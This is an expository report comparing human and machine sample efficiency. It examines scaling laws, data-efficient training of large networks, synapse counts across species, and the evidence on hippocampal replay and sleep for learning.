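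Steven Byrnes accepts that comparing a person's thirty hours of driving lessons with a company's whole dataset is unfair. He instead considers giving an existing general learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by thirty hours of lessons in a real car. If this produced a competent driver, he says, someone would have done it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Nobody has, so he concludes that the brain must be able to do something that no existing algorithm can, even with the same experience.

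This version avoids the problem of unequal starting points, but it relies on nobody having succeeded at something that would be expensive to attempt. In the same exchange, an opponent gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing agent could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The agent would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. Byrnes rejects the idea that size or computing cost is the obstacle. They disagree about what a much larger network could learn from the same experience, and nobody has trained one that big to drive.

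## Network size and the brain's synapse count

How much a network could learn about driving from a teenager's experience depends partly on its size. The human brain has perhaps 10 to 20 times as many synapses as the largest language models have parameters, which might explain why people need so little data. If size alone explained it, the fourth premise of the argument would be false, and engineers could close the data gap by training larger networks with current methods.

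### Why larger networks need less data

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that larger language models are much more sample-efficient than smaller ones. A larger model reaches a lower loss from the same text, and needs fewer tokens and fewer training steps to reach a given loss (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). In the 2020 fits, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text cut it by about 6%.

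Kaplan and colleagues advised developers who could use ten times as much computation to make the network 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded instead that size and text should grow in equal proportion, after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tests.

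Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that adds a term for size to the scaling law Frank fitted to his small models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, E is the loss that can't be removed, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

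### What unlimited size would buy

The formula shows how much data a developer could save by making a network as large as possible. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the parameters has to halve the text. The best split is the one where a 1% increase in either N or D would lower the loss by the same amount. At that point,

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

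so the size term is β/α times the data term. The two terms together are 1 + β/α times the data term, or 1.82 times it with the published exponents.

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the text can shrink by a factor of

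(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

This calculation underlies Patel's claim in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that making a model unlimited in size would reduce the data it needs only about tenfold.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants were wrong because the fitting software had stopped too early. They read the losses of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots on a chart in the 2022 paper, then fitted the formula again. The corrected exponents, 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β, reduce the saving from 8.5-fold to 7.1-fold. Moving either exponent by its standard error keeps the saving between about 6-fold and 8-fold.

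| Parameters multiplied by | Data saving, published constants | Data saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| No limit | 8.5 | 7.1 |

Patel equates the brain's 100 trillion synapses with 100 trillion parameters and estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion, a twentieth as many. By the formula, a network 20 times larger needs about a quarter of the data. Even unlimited size would only narrow the gap between a recent model and an adult from 25,000- to 110,000-fold to about 3,000- to 15,000-fold. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

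### Where the formula stops being reliable

The factor of seven or eight applies only to a model trained with the best ratio of text to size, about 20 tokens per parameter. Many models are trained on far more text per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run once people start using it. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its size term is more than five times its data term, so an unlimited network could match its loss with about 166 times less text. Most of this saving doesn't require a huge network. By the same formula, a model with 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss with about 640 billion tokens, 23 times less text. Some of the data gap for small models therefore comes from the choice to make them cheap to run.

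This matters less for the largest models. Patel's figures of 5 trillion parameters and tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens put many of them near the best ratio of tokens to parameters, so his estimate is about right for those models if the formula holds.

But applying the formula to a brain means extrapolating far beyond the data it was fitted to. A literate 20-year-old has encountered perhaps 400 million words, or about 530 million tokens, which is 0.000005 tokens per synapse. The formula already failed below 0.4 tokens per parameter. Five of the 2022 runs were in that range, and some of the larger models among them had losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar amounts of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain this and left the five runs out of their fit.

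If one applies the formula anyway, a network with 100 trillion parameters that read those 530 million tokens would match a network of about 150 million parameters that read 3.8 billion. The smaller network is about the size of the GPT-2 models in Frank's study of word learning. Nearly all of the larger network would be wasted, because with 530 million tokens, 17 billion parameters are enough to bring the size term down to a tenth of the data term, and the brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so evolution would be unlikely to maintain so many synapses if they helped so little. Either the formula doesn't describe what a brain does with its connections, or most of those connections serve purposes other than predicting words.

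The formula also doesn't separate the amount of text from the amount of training. Hoffmann and colleagues' models read each piece of text only once, so D measured both. As the 2022 paper explains, the data term includes the loss from stopping after a limited number of steps. A network with little text can take more steps by rereading it, so the formula can't show how much a large network could learn from a fixed amount of text.

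### Training large networks on little text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues ran the experiment that Patel's calculation stands in for. They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens (about 150 million words), within the range a person might encounter by adulthood, and looked for the lowest loss that any amount of computation could reach.

The starting point was the usual method with its best settings, including repeated passes over the text. With this method, making the network larger soon stopped helping. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because its extra capacity let it memorise more of the text.

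The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so makes memorising harder. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss fell steadily as the networks grew. Kim and colleagues also trained several networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling.

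| Method, with 200 million tokens | How much text the usual method would need |
|---|---|
| One network with 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times as much |
| One network of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 2.29 times as much |
| Five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times as much |
| Unlimited networks of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 5.17 times as much |

The table gives little support to the idea that size alone makes the brain efficient. A single network with 1.4 billion parameters gets most of the benefit that unlimited size would give. By the fitted curve, a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would lower the loss by only about 0.04 more. Three medium-sized networks together have a lower loss than the curve predicts for a single network of any size. Kim and colleagues think this may be because each network learns only some of the features useful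 for predicting text.

More computation on the same data can provide some of the benefit of a larger network. Kim and colleagues had a network with 300 million parameters write new text, then trained a new network of the same size on a mixture of this and the original text. The second network matched the limit for a single network of any size.

The 5.17-fold saving is on top of whatever the usual method gained from repeating the text, so the total saving over a single pass is larger. The experiments went up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves imply that the saving would last beyond that, though Kim and colleagues expect these fits to be noisy. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, they also reported that, for an already pretrained model, their methods needed 17.5 times less data on mathematical text than continuing the usual training.

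Progress since then has been quick. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes an ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in all, trained on 100 million tokens. The ensemble matched the loss that a standard model needs a billion tokens to reach. Q Labs announced this tenfold saving in March 2026, after a few weeks of work. Later work on the same benchmark raised the saving to about 13-fold on loss, and to 16-fold on average across a few tests of science questions and everyday reasoning. These are the developers' own figures, measured against a baseline not designed to save data.

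A 13-fold reduction in data would still leave a gap of about 2,000-fold, down from 25,000-fold. But these results weaken Patel's inference that people must be on a different curve because scaling can't close the gap. Researchers moved ordinary networks to a better curve in a few months, without replacing backpropagation. Developers had little reason to look for such methods earlier because they had plenty of web text, and nobody knows how much further the methods can be improved.

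The results also make it harder to treat size and algorithm as separate explanations. A larger network did worse than a smaller one under the usual training but better under heavier weight decay. If the brain benefits from its size, it must have a way to keep a huge network from simply memorising its experience, and that would be part of its algorithm.

### How many synapses a brain has

Researchers estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by counting them in small tissue samples under a microscope and multiplying their density by the volume of the region. Yong Tang and colleagues did this in 2001 with the brains of five young men and estimated an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the human brain.

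A newer sample suggests a lower number. In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of one cubic millimetre of a person's temporal cortex, made by photographing thousands of thin slices with an electron microscope. Software found about 150 million synapses in it. The neocortex has a volume of about half a litre, so at the same density it would contain about 75 trillion synapses. The usual estimate of 100 trillion is therefore reasonable, but it could be wrong by a factor of two for the neocortex alone.

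The number also changes with age. In 1979 the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses in one layer of the frontal cortex in 21 brains, from newborns to people of 90. The density at birth was about the same as in adults. It rose to about 50% above that level between the ages of one and two, then fell until about 16. In 2011 Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues found that the decline continues into the twenties in part of the prefrontal cortex. A growing brain makes more synapses than it will keep, then removes many of them in a process called pruning.

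Pruning doesn't fit well with the idea that more synapses make a learner more efficient. If sample efficiency followed the synapse count, people should learn best as toddlers and get steadily worse until adulthood. Frank's exponents show toddlers getting better at learning words up to at least age three, and older children and adults learn most new skills from fewer examples than toddlers do. But knowledge and attention grow over the same years, which could hide a small loss from pruning. Pruning might also save energy after the brain has learned the most important things. Engineers do something similar when they train a large network and then remove many of its parameters, usually with little loss of ability.

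### What a synapse is worth

Comparing 100 trillion synapses with 5 trillion parameters assumes that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. One way to check is to estimate how much information a synapse can store. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a tiny piece of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. In a few places, one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses had the same history of activity, so any difference in their size showed how imprecisely a brain sets a synapse's strength. The sizes were nearly identical. Bartol's team calculated that synapses in that tissue could have about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits of information each.

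At that rate, 100 trillion synapses could store about 59 terabytes. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, so a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes. The brain is therefore about 6 times larger than the model by storage, compared with 20 times larger by the number of synapses and parameters. Models often work nearly as well when developers round each parameter to about 4 bits, which brings the storage ratio back to about 20. One parameter per synapse is therefore a sensible estimate for storage, if synapses in the human cortex resemble those in a rat's hippocampus.

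One synapse would correspond to more than one parameter if Sutskever is right that neurons may compute more than people think. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London built a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict its output from its inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which respond to an input more strongly when nearby inputs are active. Without them, one hidden layer was enough.

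The deep network needed its parameters to imitate the physics of a neuron's branches, which neurons of the same type largely share, so this result doesn't mean that each neuron counts as thousands of extra parameters for learning. What a neuron learns during a lifetime would still be stored mostly in the strengths and positions of its synapses. Similarly, a transistor's behaviour takes many numbers to describe, though a computer chip uses it as a switch. Nobody has done the reverse and measured how many real neurons it takes to imitate a layer of an artificial network.

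Counting synapses makes the brain look larger than an artificial network that could do the same job, partly because the brain duplicates its visual detectors. A convolutional network shares one small filter across a whole picture, while the visual cortex needs a separate copy of each detector, with its own synapses, for every part of the visual field. This duplication probably affects the total only modestly, because the areas that process simple visual features hold a small share of the brain's synapses.

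### Experience per connection

With one parameter per synapse, it is possible to compare how much language each learner gets for each of its connections.

| Learner | Connections | Different tokens met | Tokens per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Llama 3 model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Kim and colleagues' five networks | 7 billion | 200 million | 0.03 |
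| Q Labs' ensemble | 18 billion | 100 million | 0.006 |
| Literate 20-year-old | 100 trillion | 530 million | 0.000005 |

Under Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a network as large as the brain should be trained on 2,000 trillion tokens, about four million times as many as a person encounters. Q Labs' ensemble is closer to the brain than Chinchilla is in language per connection, but its ratio is still about a thousand times the brain's.

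The comparison leaves out the other senses, and the answer depends heavily on the data rate assumed for them. At Koch and colleagues' rate for the optic nerve, a 12-year-old has received about 24 bits of visual data per synapse, similar to the roughly 80 bits in Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, the figure is 0.00002 bits per synapse. These estimates differ by a factor of about a million, which is too far apart to show whether the brain is short of data for its size.

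Geoffrey Hinton made the same comparison in a 2014 question-and-answer session on Reddit. He reasoned that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so a person would have to set about 100,000 synapses per second. He concluded that people must learn mostly without a teacher, because only the senses supply enough information to set that many. But the calculation assumes that experience must determine the strength of every synapse. The brain could instead have far more synapses than it needs, many of them unimportant, as in oversized artificial networks.

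### Large and small brains

Animals provide another test, since their brains vary in size far more than people's. If a large brain were the main reason for learning from few examples, animals with small brains should need many more. A honeybee has about a million neurons, but it learns which colour or scent marks food after a few visits.

Mice can learn quickly too. In 2021 Matthew Rosenberg, Markus Meister and colleagues let mice explore a maze with 64 dead ends, one of which supplied water. Thirsty mice learned to run straight to it after about ten drinks. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and perhaps a few hundred billion synapses, roughly as many as GPT-3 has parameters. Meister's group estimated that the mice learned about a thousand times faster than mice usually do in laboratory tasks that require choosing between two options, though the brain was the same size in both cases. Mice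 need to remember where food and water are in tunnels, and evolution has probably prepared them for tasks like the maze.

The same problem of preparation affects comparisons between species. In 1949 Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of short problems, in each of which one of two new objects always hid food. By the end, the monkeys chose correctly on the second try about 97% of the time, so one example was almost always enough. Rats did far worse on visual versions of the task, but in 1974 Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz gave rats similar problems with smells, and the rats learned to solve new ones quickly. The visual results alone had seemed to show the advantage of a larger brain.

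Large brains don't guarantee unusual learning ability either. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, nearly twice as many as a person. Nobody has shown that it learns faster than people do, though whales are hard to test. Brain weight can also mislead, because birds pack their neurons much more densely than apes do. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, a 2020 study of eight hand-raised birds, found that ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most tests in a set designed for apes. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, but the difference in neurons is much smaller.

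In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern points to similar evidence among people. Brain volume correlates only weakly with intelligence, and some children who lose half of the brain to surgery early in life recover a surprising amount of ability. If people had only just enough synapses to learn from their experience, removing half of them should do much more damage.

These comparisons don't rule out a role for size in skills that only people have. No bee or mouse learns grammar or algebra, and a brain might have to be large to learn them. In that case, size would determine what a learner can learn and have much less effect on how many examples each new skill takes. The formula for language models allows for this, because a small network can't reach a low loss however much text it is trained on.

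### Gwern's proposal

Gwern thinks that the brain's many connections and its poor memory have the same cause. GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, yet it stores far more facts than any person and can memorise a page after one exposure. People forget most of what they read but generalise more reliably. In Gwern's view, today's networks settle on the nearest solution that fits their data, and that solution relies heavily on memorising. A brain might be so oversized, and change so much at each learning step, that it skips such solutions and reaches a simpler rule that works on new cases.

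An effect called grokking gives the idea some support. Researchers have trained small networks on arithmetic problems, which the networks quickly memorised while still failing on problems they hadn't seen. After much more training on the same problems, some of the networks began to solve the unseen ones too. Weight decay made this more likely. Researchers who examined some of these networks found that they had switched from stored answers to a general method of calculation.

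Gwern proposes to cause the same switch in a language model. The network would have more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps more than 100 trillion. It would train on about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible, and could go over them several times. The learning rate would repeatedly rise to a high value and fall again. Each rise would "catapult" the network out of its current solution, and each fall would let it settle into a better one. Gwern compares the temporary increases in error to the stages of childhood, when children learning a new ability often make mistakes they didn't make before.

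If the proposal is right, a network trained this way should remember little of its text, score poorly on tests of facts, and resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a network but that people barely notice. Gwern suggests starting with arithmetic and judging the networks only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, since an average over easy ones would hide any improvement. The important result would be a better exponent in the scaling law, because the advantage would then grow with more data. A better constant would give only a fixed improvement, like the ones Kim and colleagues found.

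Gwern calls the whole idea "unlikely" and says there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on repeatedly raising the learning rate in large ones. The essay cites Kim and colleagues and Slowrun as consistent with it, because both used large networks, strong measures against memorising and many passes over little text. Their results support it less than these similarities suggest, since Kim and colleagues' loss fell smoothly as the networks grew, with no sudden switch, and a single network gained almost nothing beyond a few billion parameters. The catapulting might still appear in much larger networks or with a different learning rate, but no experiment has shown it in a language model.

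One pass over 100 million words with a network of 100 trillion parameters would take about 8 × 10²² operations, about a seventh of what DeepMind used to train Gopher, so computation probably isn't what prevents the full test. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the parameters alone would fill about 200 terabytes. Finding a learning-rate schedule that works would probably take many failed attempts, which would add to the cost.

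## Hippocampal replay and sleep

The argument from the data gap also assumes that extra processing of each sample doesn't explain why people learn from so little. Kim and colleagues' networks learned more from a fixed text by going over it repeatedly, and the brain may do something similar, since recordings from sleeping rats show neurons repeating patterns of activity from the day. If a child's brain rehearses each sentence hundreds of times, hearing it once may teach the child as much as hundreds of passes teach a network, and the brain's learning rule could be quite ordinary.

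### Place cells and ripples

The hippocampus is a curved strip of tissue deep in each side of the brain. People and animals need it to form new memories of events and places. As a rat runs along a track, place cells in its hippocampus fire one after another, each at its own spot, so a researcher who records enough of them can tell where the rat is.

When the rat rests, eats or sleeps deeply, many of these neurons fire together in short bursts called sharp-wave ripples. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, a review, reports that they last 40 to 120 milliseconds and oscillate at 140 to 250 cycles a second.

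Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton looked for traces of waking experience in this activity in *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep* (1994). They recorded dozens of neurons at once in three rats as the animals slept, searched for food and slept again, for about 20 minutes each. Pairs of place cells with overlapping spots, which fire together when the rat passes, also fired together more often in the second sleep than in the first. Pairs whose spots lay far apart did not. The first sleep served as a baseline, which rules out the possibility that the overlapping pairs had always fired together this often. The effect was strongest during ripples and faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, though other researchers have since found reactivation that lasts for hours after a rat explores a new place.

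Later work showed that the cells also repeat the order in which they fired, as *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep’s Function on Memory and Cognition* describes. Researchers call this replay. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* puts replayed movement at about 20 times the animal's real speed, so a two-second run is replayed in a tenth of a second. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson found that rats resting at the end of a track replayed the run backwards, which might help a brain work out which steps led to a reward.

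REM sleep may have a slower kind of replay. Louie and Wilson (2001), in *Temporally structured replay of awake hippocampal ensemble activity*, found sequences of hippocampal activity during REM sleep that replayed tens of seconds to minutes of a rat's waking activity at roughly the original speed.

### Fast and slow learning

The main theory of what replay is for came from studies of amnesia. In the 1950s surgeons treating a man known as HM removed large parts of his hippocampus on both sides. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, and he lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but he kept older ones. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, note a similar pattern in animals. Rats performed at chance if researchers damaged the hippocampus within a day of learning, and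 much better if the damage came later. If the memory had only faded, the rats would have done worse after a longer delay, so the way the brain stored it must have changed.

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores a compressed sketch of an experience. Later, during recall, rest or sleep, it brings the full pattern back in the neocortex, and the cortical synapses change slightly each time. After enough repetitions, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus. This process may be very slow, since in the most severe cases of amnesia the lost memories stretch back 15 years or more.

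The theory also explains why the neocortex doesn't learn faster. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* describes how an artificial network can suddenly lose old knowledge when it learns something new, because both are stored in the same connections. McClelland and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had learned facts about birds, fish and plants. When they trained it only on penguins, which swim and don't fly, it learned quickly but lost some of its knowledge about other animals. When they mixed penguins in with the old examples, it learned more slowly and kept the old facts. Replay would let the brain mix new examples with old ones in the same way.

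Adults learning new words show signs of both systems. A network trained to recognise speech can't quickly add one word without overwriting others, according to *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* (2024), so fast word learning needs another mechanism. In 2007 Nicolas Dumay and Gareth Gaskell taught people invented words such as "shadowks". They recognised the new words the same day, but "shadowks" slowed their recognition of "shadow", as similar-sounding real words do, only after a night's sleep. They had stored the word at once, but it took longer to join the rest of their vocabulary.

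On this account, the neocortex may need as many repetitions as an artificial network does, and the hippocampus supplies them by replaying a single experience. That supports the rival explanation, that human sample efficiency doesn't come from a better learning algorithm. But the theory still needs synapses that can store an event immediately, which backpropagation with small steps doesn't provide, so the hippocampus could be using a better algorithm.

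Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) updated the theory to allow the neocortex to learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows. An adult, who already has better priors than a newborn, would then also need less replay to add to them.

### Disrupting and prolonging ripples

In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009), Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues tested whether ripples matter for spatial memory by interrupting them in rats. They trained the rats to remember which three arms of an eight-armed maze held food. During the hour after each session, equipment detected ripples as they began and cut most of them short with an electrical pulse. Control rats received their pulses slightly later, between ripples. The rats whose ripples were interrupted learned the maze less well than the controls.

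Ego-Stengel and Wilson trained rats on two similar navigation tasks every day, with an hour of rest after each. They interrupted hippocampal ripples only during the rest after one of the tasks, so each rat served as its own control. *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010) reports that the rats learned the other task significantly faster, although the pulses used to interrupt the ripples hadn't changed how much they slept.

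Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues (2012) interrupted ripples while rats were awake and learning to visit the outer arms of a W-shaped track in turn. The rats did worse at choosing the correct outer arm, which required remembering where they had just been, but they still learned to return to the centre. The result may not extend to all spatial memory, since Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) report in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* that rats memorised new sets of locations equally well with and without awake ripples.

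Antonio Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) lengthened ripples in rats by using light to keep hippocampal neurons active past a ripple's normal end. This improved the rats' memory in a maze, while cutting off the later part of long ripples impaired it. *Differential ripple propagation along the hippocampal longitudinal axis* explains that ripples longer than 100 milliseconds are a minority, but become more common in new places and when a task demands memory.

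These experiments show that ripples contribute to learning, but not that they replace most of the experience an animal would otherwise need. The rats in the 2009 and 2010 studies still learned, but more slowly or less well. But the researchers interrupted ripples for only an hour at a time, so the rats could still replay the maze during the rest of the day and night. *Deficit in hippocampal ripples does not preclude spatial memory formation* studied a lasting impairment, in mice bred to develop features of Alzheimer's disease. These mice had far fewer normal ripples but learned which maze arms held food about as well as healthy mice, though other parts of their spatial memory suffered. Their cortex produced more ripples, which may have compensated.

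### How much sleep helps people

Researchers can prompt memories in sleeping people with a smell or sound. Björn Rasch and colleagues (2007) had volunteers learn the positions of pairs of cards while smelling a rose scent. When the researchers released the scent again during deep sleep, the volunteers remembered about 97% of the positions they had known the evening before, compared with about 86% after a night without it. Releasing it during REM sleep or while they were awake didn't help. In a 2020 meta-analysis of about 90 experiments on prompting memories during sleep, Xiaoqing Hu and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations.

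Ordinary sleep has an effect of similar size. In 2021 Selma Berres and Edgar Erdfelder combined 823 comparisons between people who slept after learning and people who stayed awake. The sleepers remembered more, by 0.44 standard deviations on average. There were signs that studies finding no benefit were less likely to be published, so the true benefit is probably smaller. In the same year Chloe Newbury and colleagues pooled studies of sleep deprivation. Losing sleep after learning reduced memory by about 0.28 standard deviations, and losing it before learning by about 0.62.

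A difference of 0.28 means that the average person who slept would score higher than about 61% of those who didn't. Losing sleep before learning does more harm than losing it afterwards, which suggests that much of sleep's value lies in preparing the brain to learn the next day rather than in repeating what it has already learned. Replay might not explain all of the benefit of sleeping after learning either, because a sleeping person encounters nothing new that could interfere with the memory.

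However, a volunteer who misses one night of sleep can still replay the material on later nights, and most of these studies tested memory for lists and pictures within a day or so. They provide little evidence about how years of sleep affect the gradual learning of a language.

### Naps and generalisation

Infants sleep more than adults and learn more per word they hear, so sleep might matter more for them. In 2006 Rebecca Gómez, Richard Bootzin and Lynn Nadel played 15-month-olds an invented language in which the first word of each phrase predicted the last. Infants who napped before the test recognised the general pattern, while those who stayed awake remembered only the particular phrases. Manuela Friedrich and colleagues (2015) taught infants aged 9 to 16 months made-up names for made-up objects. The brain responses of infants who then napped showed that they had extended the names to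 new objects of the same kind, while infants who stayed awake showed no such response.

Sabine Seehagen and colleagues (2015) found that napping also helped infants' memory. Infants aged 6 and 12 months who had watched an adult perform actions on a puppet copied them only if they had napped for at least 30 minutes within four hours of watching.

However, Denise Werchan and Gómez reported in 2014 that children aged two and a half generalised new words better if they stayed awake after learning them. They proposed that forgetting irrelevant details while awake helps children see what the examples share. No one has recorded hippocampal ripples in the children in these studies, because that requires electrodes inside the brain, so the studies link naps with generalisation but can't show that replay causes it.

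### Which experiences the brain replays

The hippocampus replays some experiences more often than others during sleep. Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, had rats run on two tracks. The rats replayed a track more often in sleep if they had run more laps on it, and less often if they already knew it well. The best predictor of sleep replay was how often they had replayed the track while awake.

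Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples*, traced this to single laps of a maze. The set of active neurons changed gradually from lap to lap, so the researchers could tell which lap a ripple was replaying. After some laps, ripples occurred while the animal consumed its reward, and these mostly replayed the lap that had just ended. During later sleep, the animals most often replayed the laps that had appeared most in those waking ripples. Within seconds of an experience, the brain seems to mark it for later replay.

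Limited replay capacity would explain why such a mark is useful. *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation* describes a simulated brain in which experiences compete for a limited number of replays during deep sleep, and recent, frequent or otherwise striking ones tend to win. This resembles active learning, except that the learner chooses among samples it has already received.

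Animals sometimes replay paths they never took. In 2010 Anoopum Gupta and colleagues found that rats in a maze with two loops sometimes replayed a shortcut they hadn't run. Freyja Ólafsdóttir and colleagues (2015) let rats see food in a maze arm behind a barrier. While the rats rested, their place cells fired in sequences that matched the arm's layout, and the same cells fired in order when the rats were later allowed in. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* describes such sequences as a way to plan shortcuts with an internal model of the environment. If so, the brain can generate new examples from what it has learned, as well as replaying its experiences. Engineers give some artificial agents a similar ability.

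The link between human replay and later memory is less consistent. *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans* summarises a study in which patients with electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment learned pictures and then napped or rested. The researchers detected the pictures' brain patterns returning in both states, but how strongly they returned didn't predict what the patients remembered. By contrast, *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* reports that the strength and precision of compressed replay during ripples do predict memory the next day.

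### How much a night could replay

Published measurements allow a rough estimate of how much experience a sleeping person replays. The calculation is original to this report.

Patients in *Electrophysiological mechanisms of human memory consolidation* had about three ripples a minute, both awake and in non-REM sleep. In *Sleep spindles mediate hippocampal-neocortical coupling during long-duration ripples*, the middle third of patients' ripples by length lasted between 46 and 59 milliseconds. If human replay is also 20 times faster than life, a 50-millisecond ripple would replay one second of experience. Eight hours of sleep includes about six hours of non-REM sleep, so a night would have about 1,100 ripples and replay about 18 minutes of experience, less than a fiftieth of a 16-hour waking day.

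The table varies the assumptions. Its third row uses ripple data from the rats in Wilson and McNaughton's study, whose ripples lasted 74 milliseconds on average and came less than two seconds apart.

| Assumption | Experience replayed in a night | Share of a 16-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Human ripple rate, 50-millisecond ripples | 18 minutes | 2% |
| Human ripple rate, 100-millisecond ripples | 36 minutes | 4% |
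| Rat ripple rate and length | 5 hours | 31% |
| Two hours of REM sleep, all of it replay at normal speed | 2 hours | 13% |
| Six hours of non-stop replay at 20 times normal speed | 120 hours | 750% |

The human figures may be too low, because an electrode detects only nearby ripples and other parts of the hippocampus may have their own. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* also reports that replay can occur outside ripples. The figures may also be too high, because researchers find an ordered sequence in only some ripples. The last row is an upper limit that no recording supports, and even at that rate the brain would replay each day's experience fewer than eight times.

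A brain that replayed only speech could do somewhat better. The average child in the Denver recordings hears about 12,300 adult words a day, or about 80 minutes of talk at 150 words a minute. Three ripples a minute for 24 hours, each replaying one second of speech, would cover 72 minutes, so the child would replay each word about once. The BabyLM competition allows its models ten passes over their text. Nobody knows the ripple rate of a healthy toddler, but it would have to be about ten times these patients' rate to match that, even if the toddler replayed nothing but speech.

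Replay could therefore repeat a few chosen episodes many times, but it can't repeat the whole stream of experience. Seeing an ibex and hearing its name might take five seconds, which would take five ripples to replay. In half of one night's ripples, a child could replay that episode 100 times, or ten such episodes ten times each. This could help explain how a child learns a striking new word from one encounter, but it explains much less about grammar or the sounds of a language, which children seem to learn from many unremarkable sentences.

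### Whether replay adds data

Steven Byrnes has a different objection to counting replay as extra data. He thinks someone who replays a memory or plays chess in their head is probably zoning out, and so isn't learning from their senses at that moment. Replay would then take the place of new data without increasing the total.

This seems right for deliberate recall, but most replay takes very little time. Waking ripples last 50 milliseconds and occur three times a minute, so they take up about 0.25% of waking time. Replay during sleep is a stronger objection, because it provides samples during the third of a person's life when almost nothing comes in from outside. Byrnes could answer that sleep itself displaces experience, but a person who never slept would gain only eight hours of input a day, or 50% more, and sleep probably has other essential functions.

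Byrnes also thinks a machine's imagined practice should count as part of its training. He says that even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the other 39,999,900, all 40 million would still matter for understanding it. By the same standard, a person's replayed experience should count toward their total. Based on the estimate from human recordings, replay would add a few percent to that total, so it would barely change the ratio between human and machine experience under either method of counting.

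### Children with hippocampal damage

People whose hippocampus was damaged in childhood provide a more direct test. If children need to store and replay episodes to learn language from so few words, children with this damage should learn it very slowly. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had suffered it at birth, at age four and at age nine. Scans showed their hippocampi were roughly half the normal size. They couldn't reliably remember the day's events, find their way in familiar places or keep appointments. But all three had attended mainstream schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. Researchers call the condition developmental amnesia.

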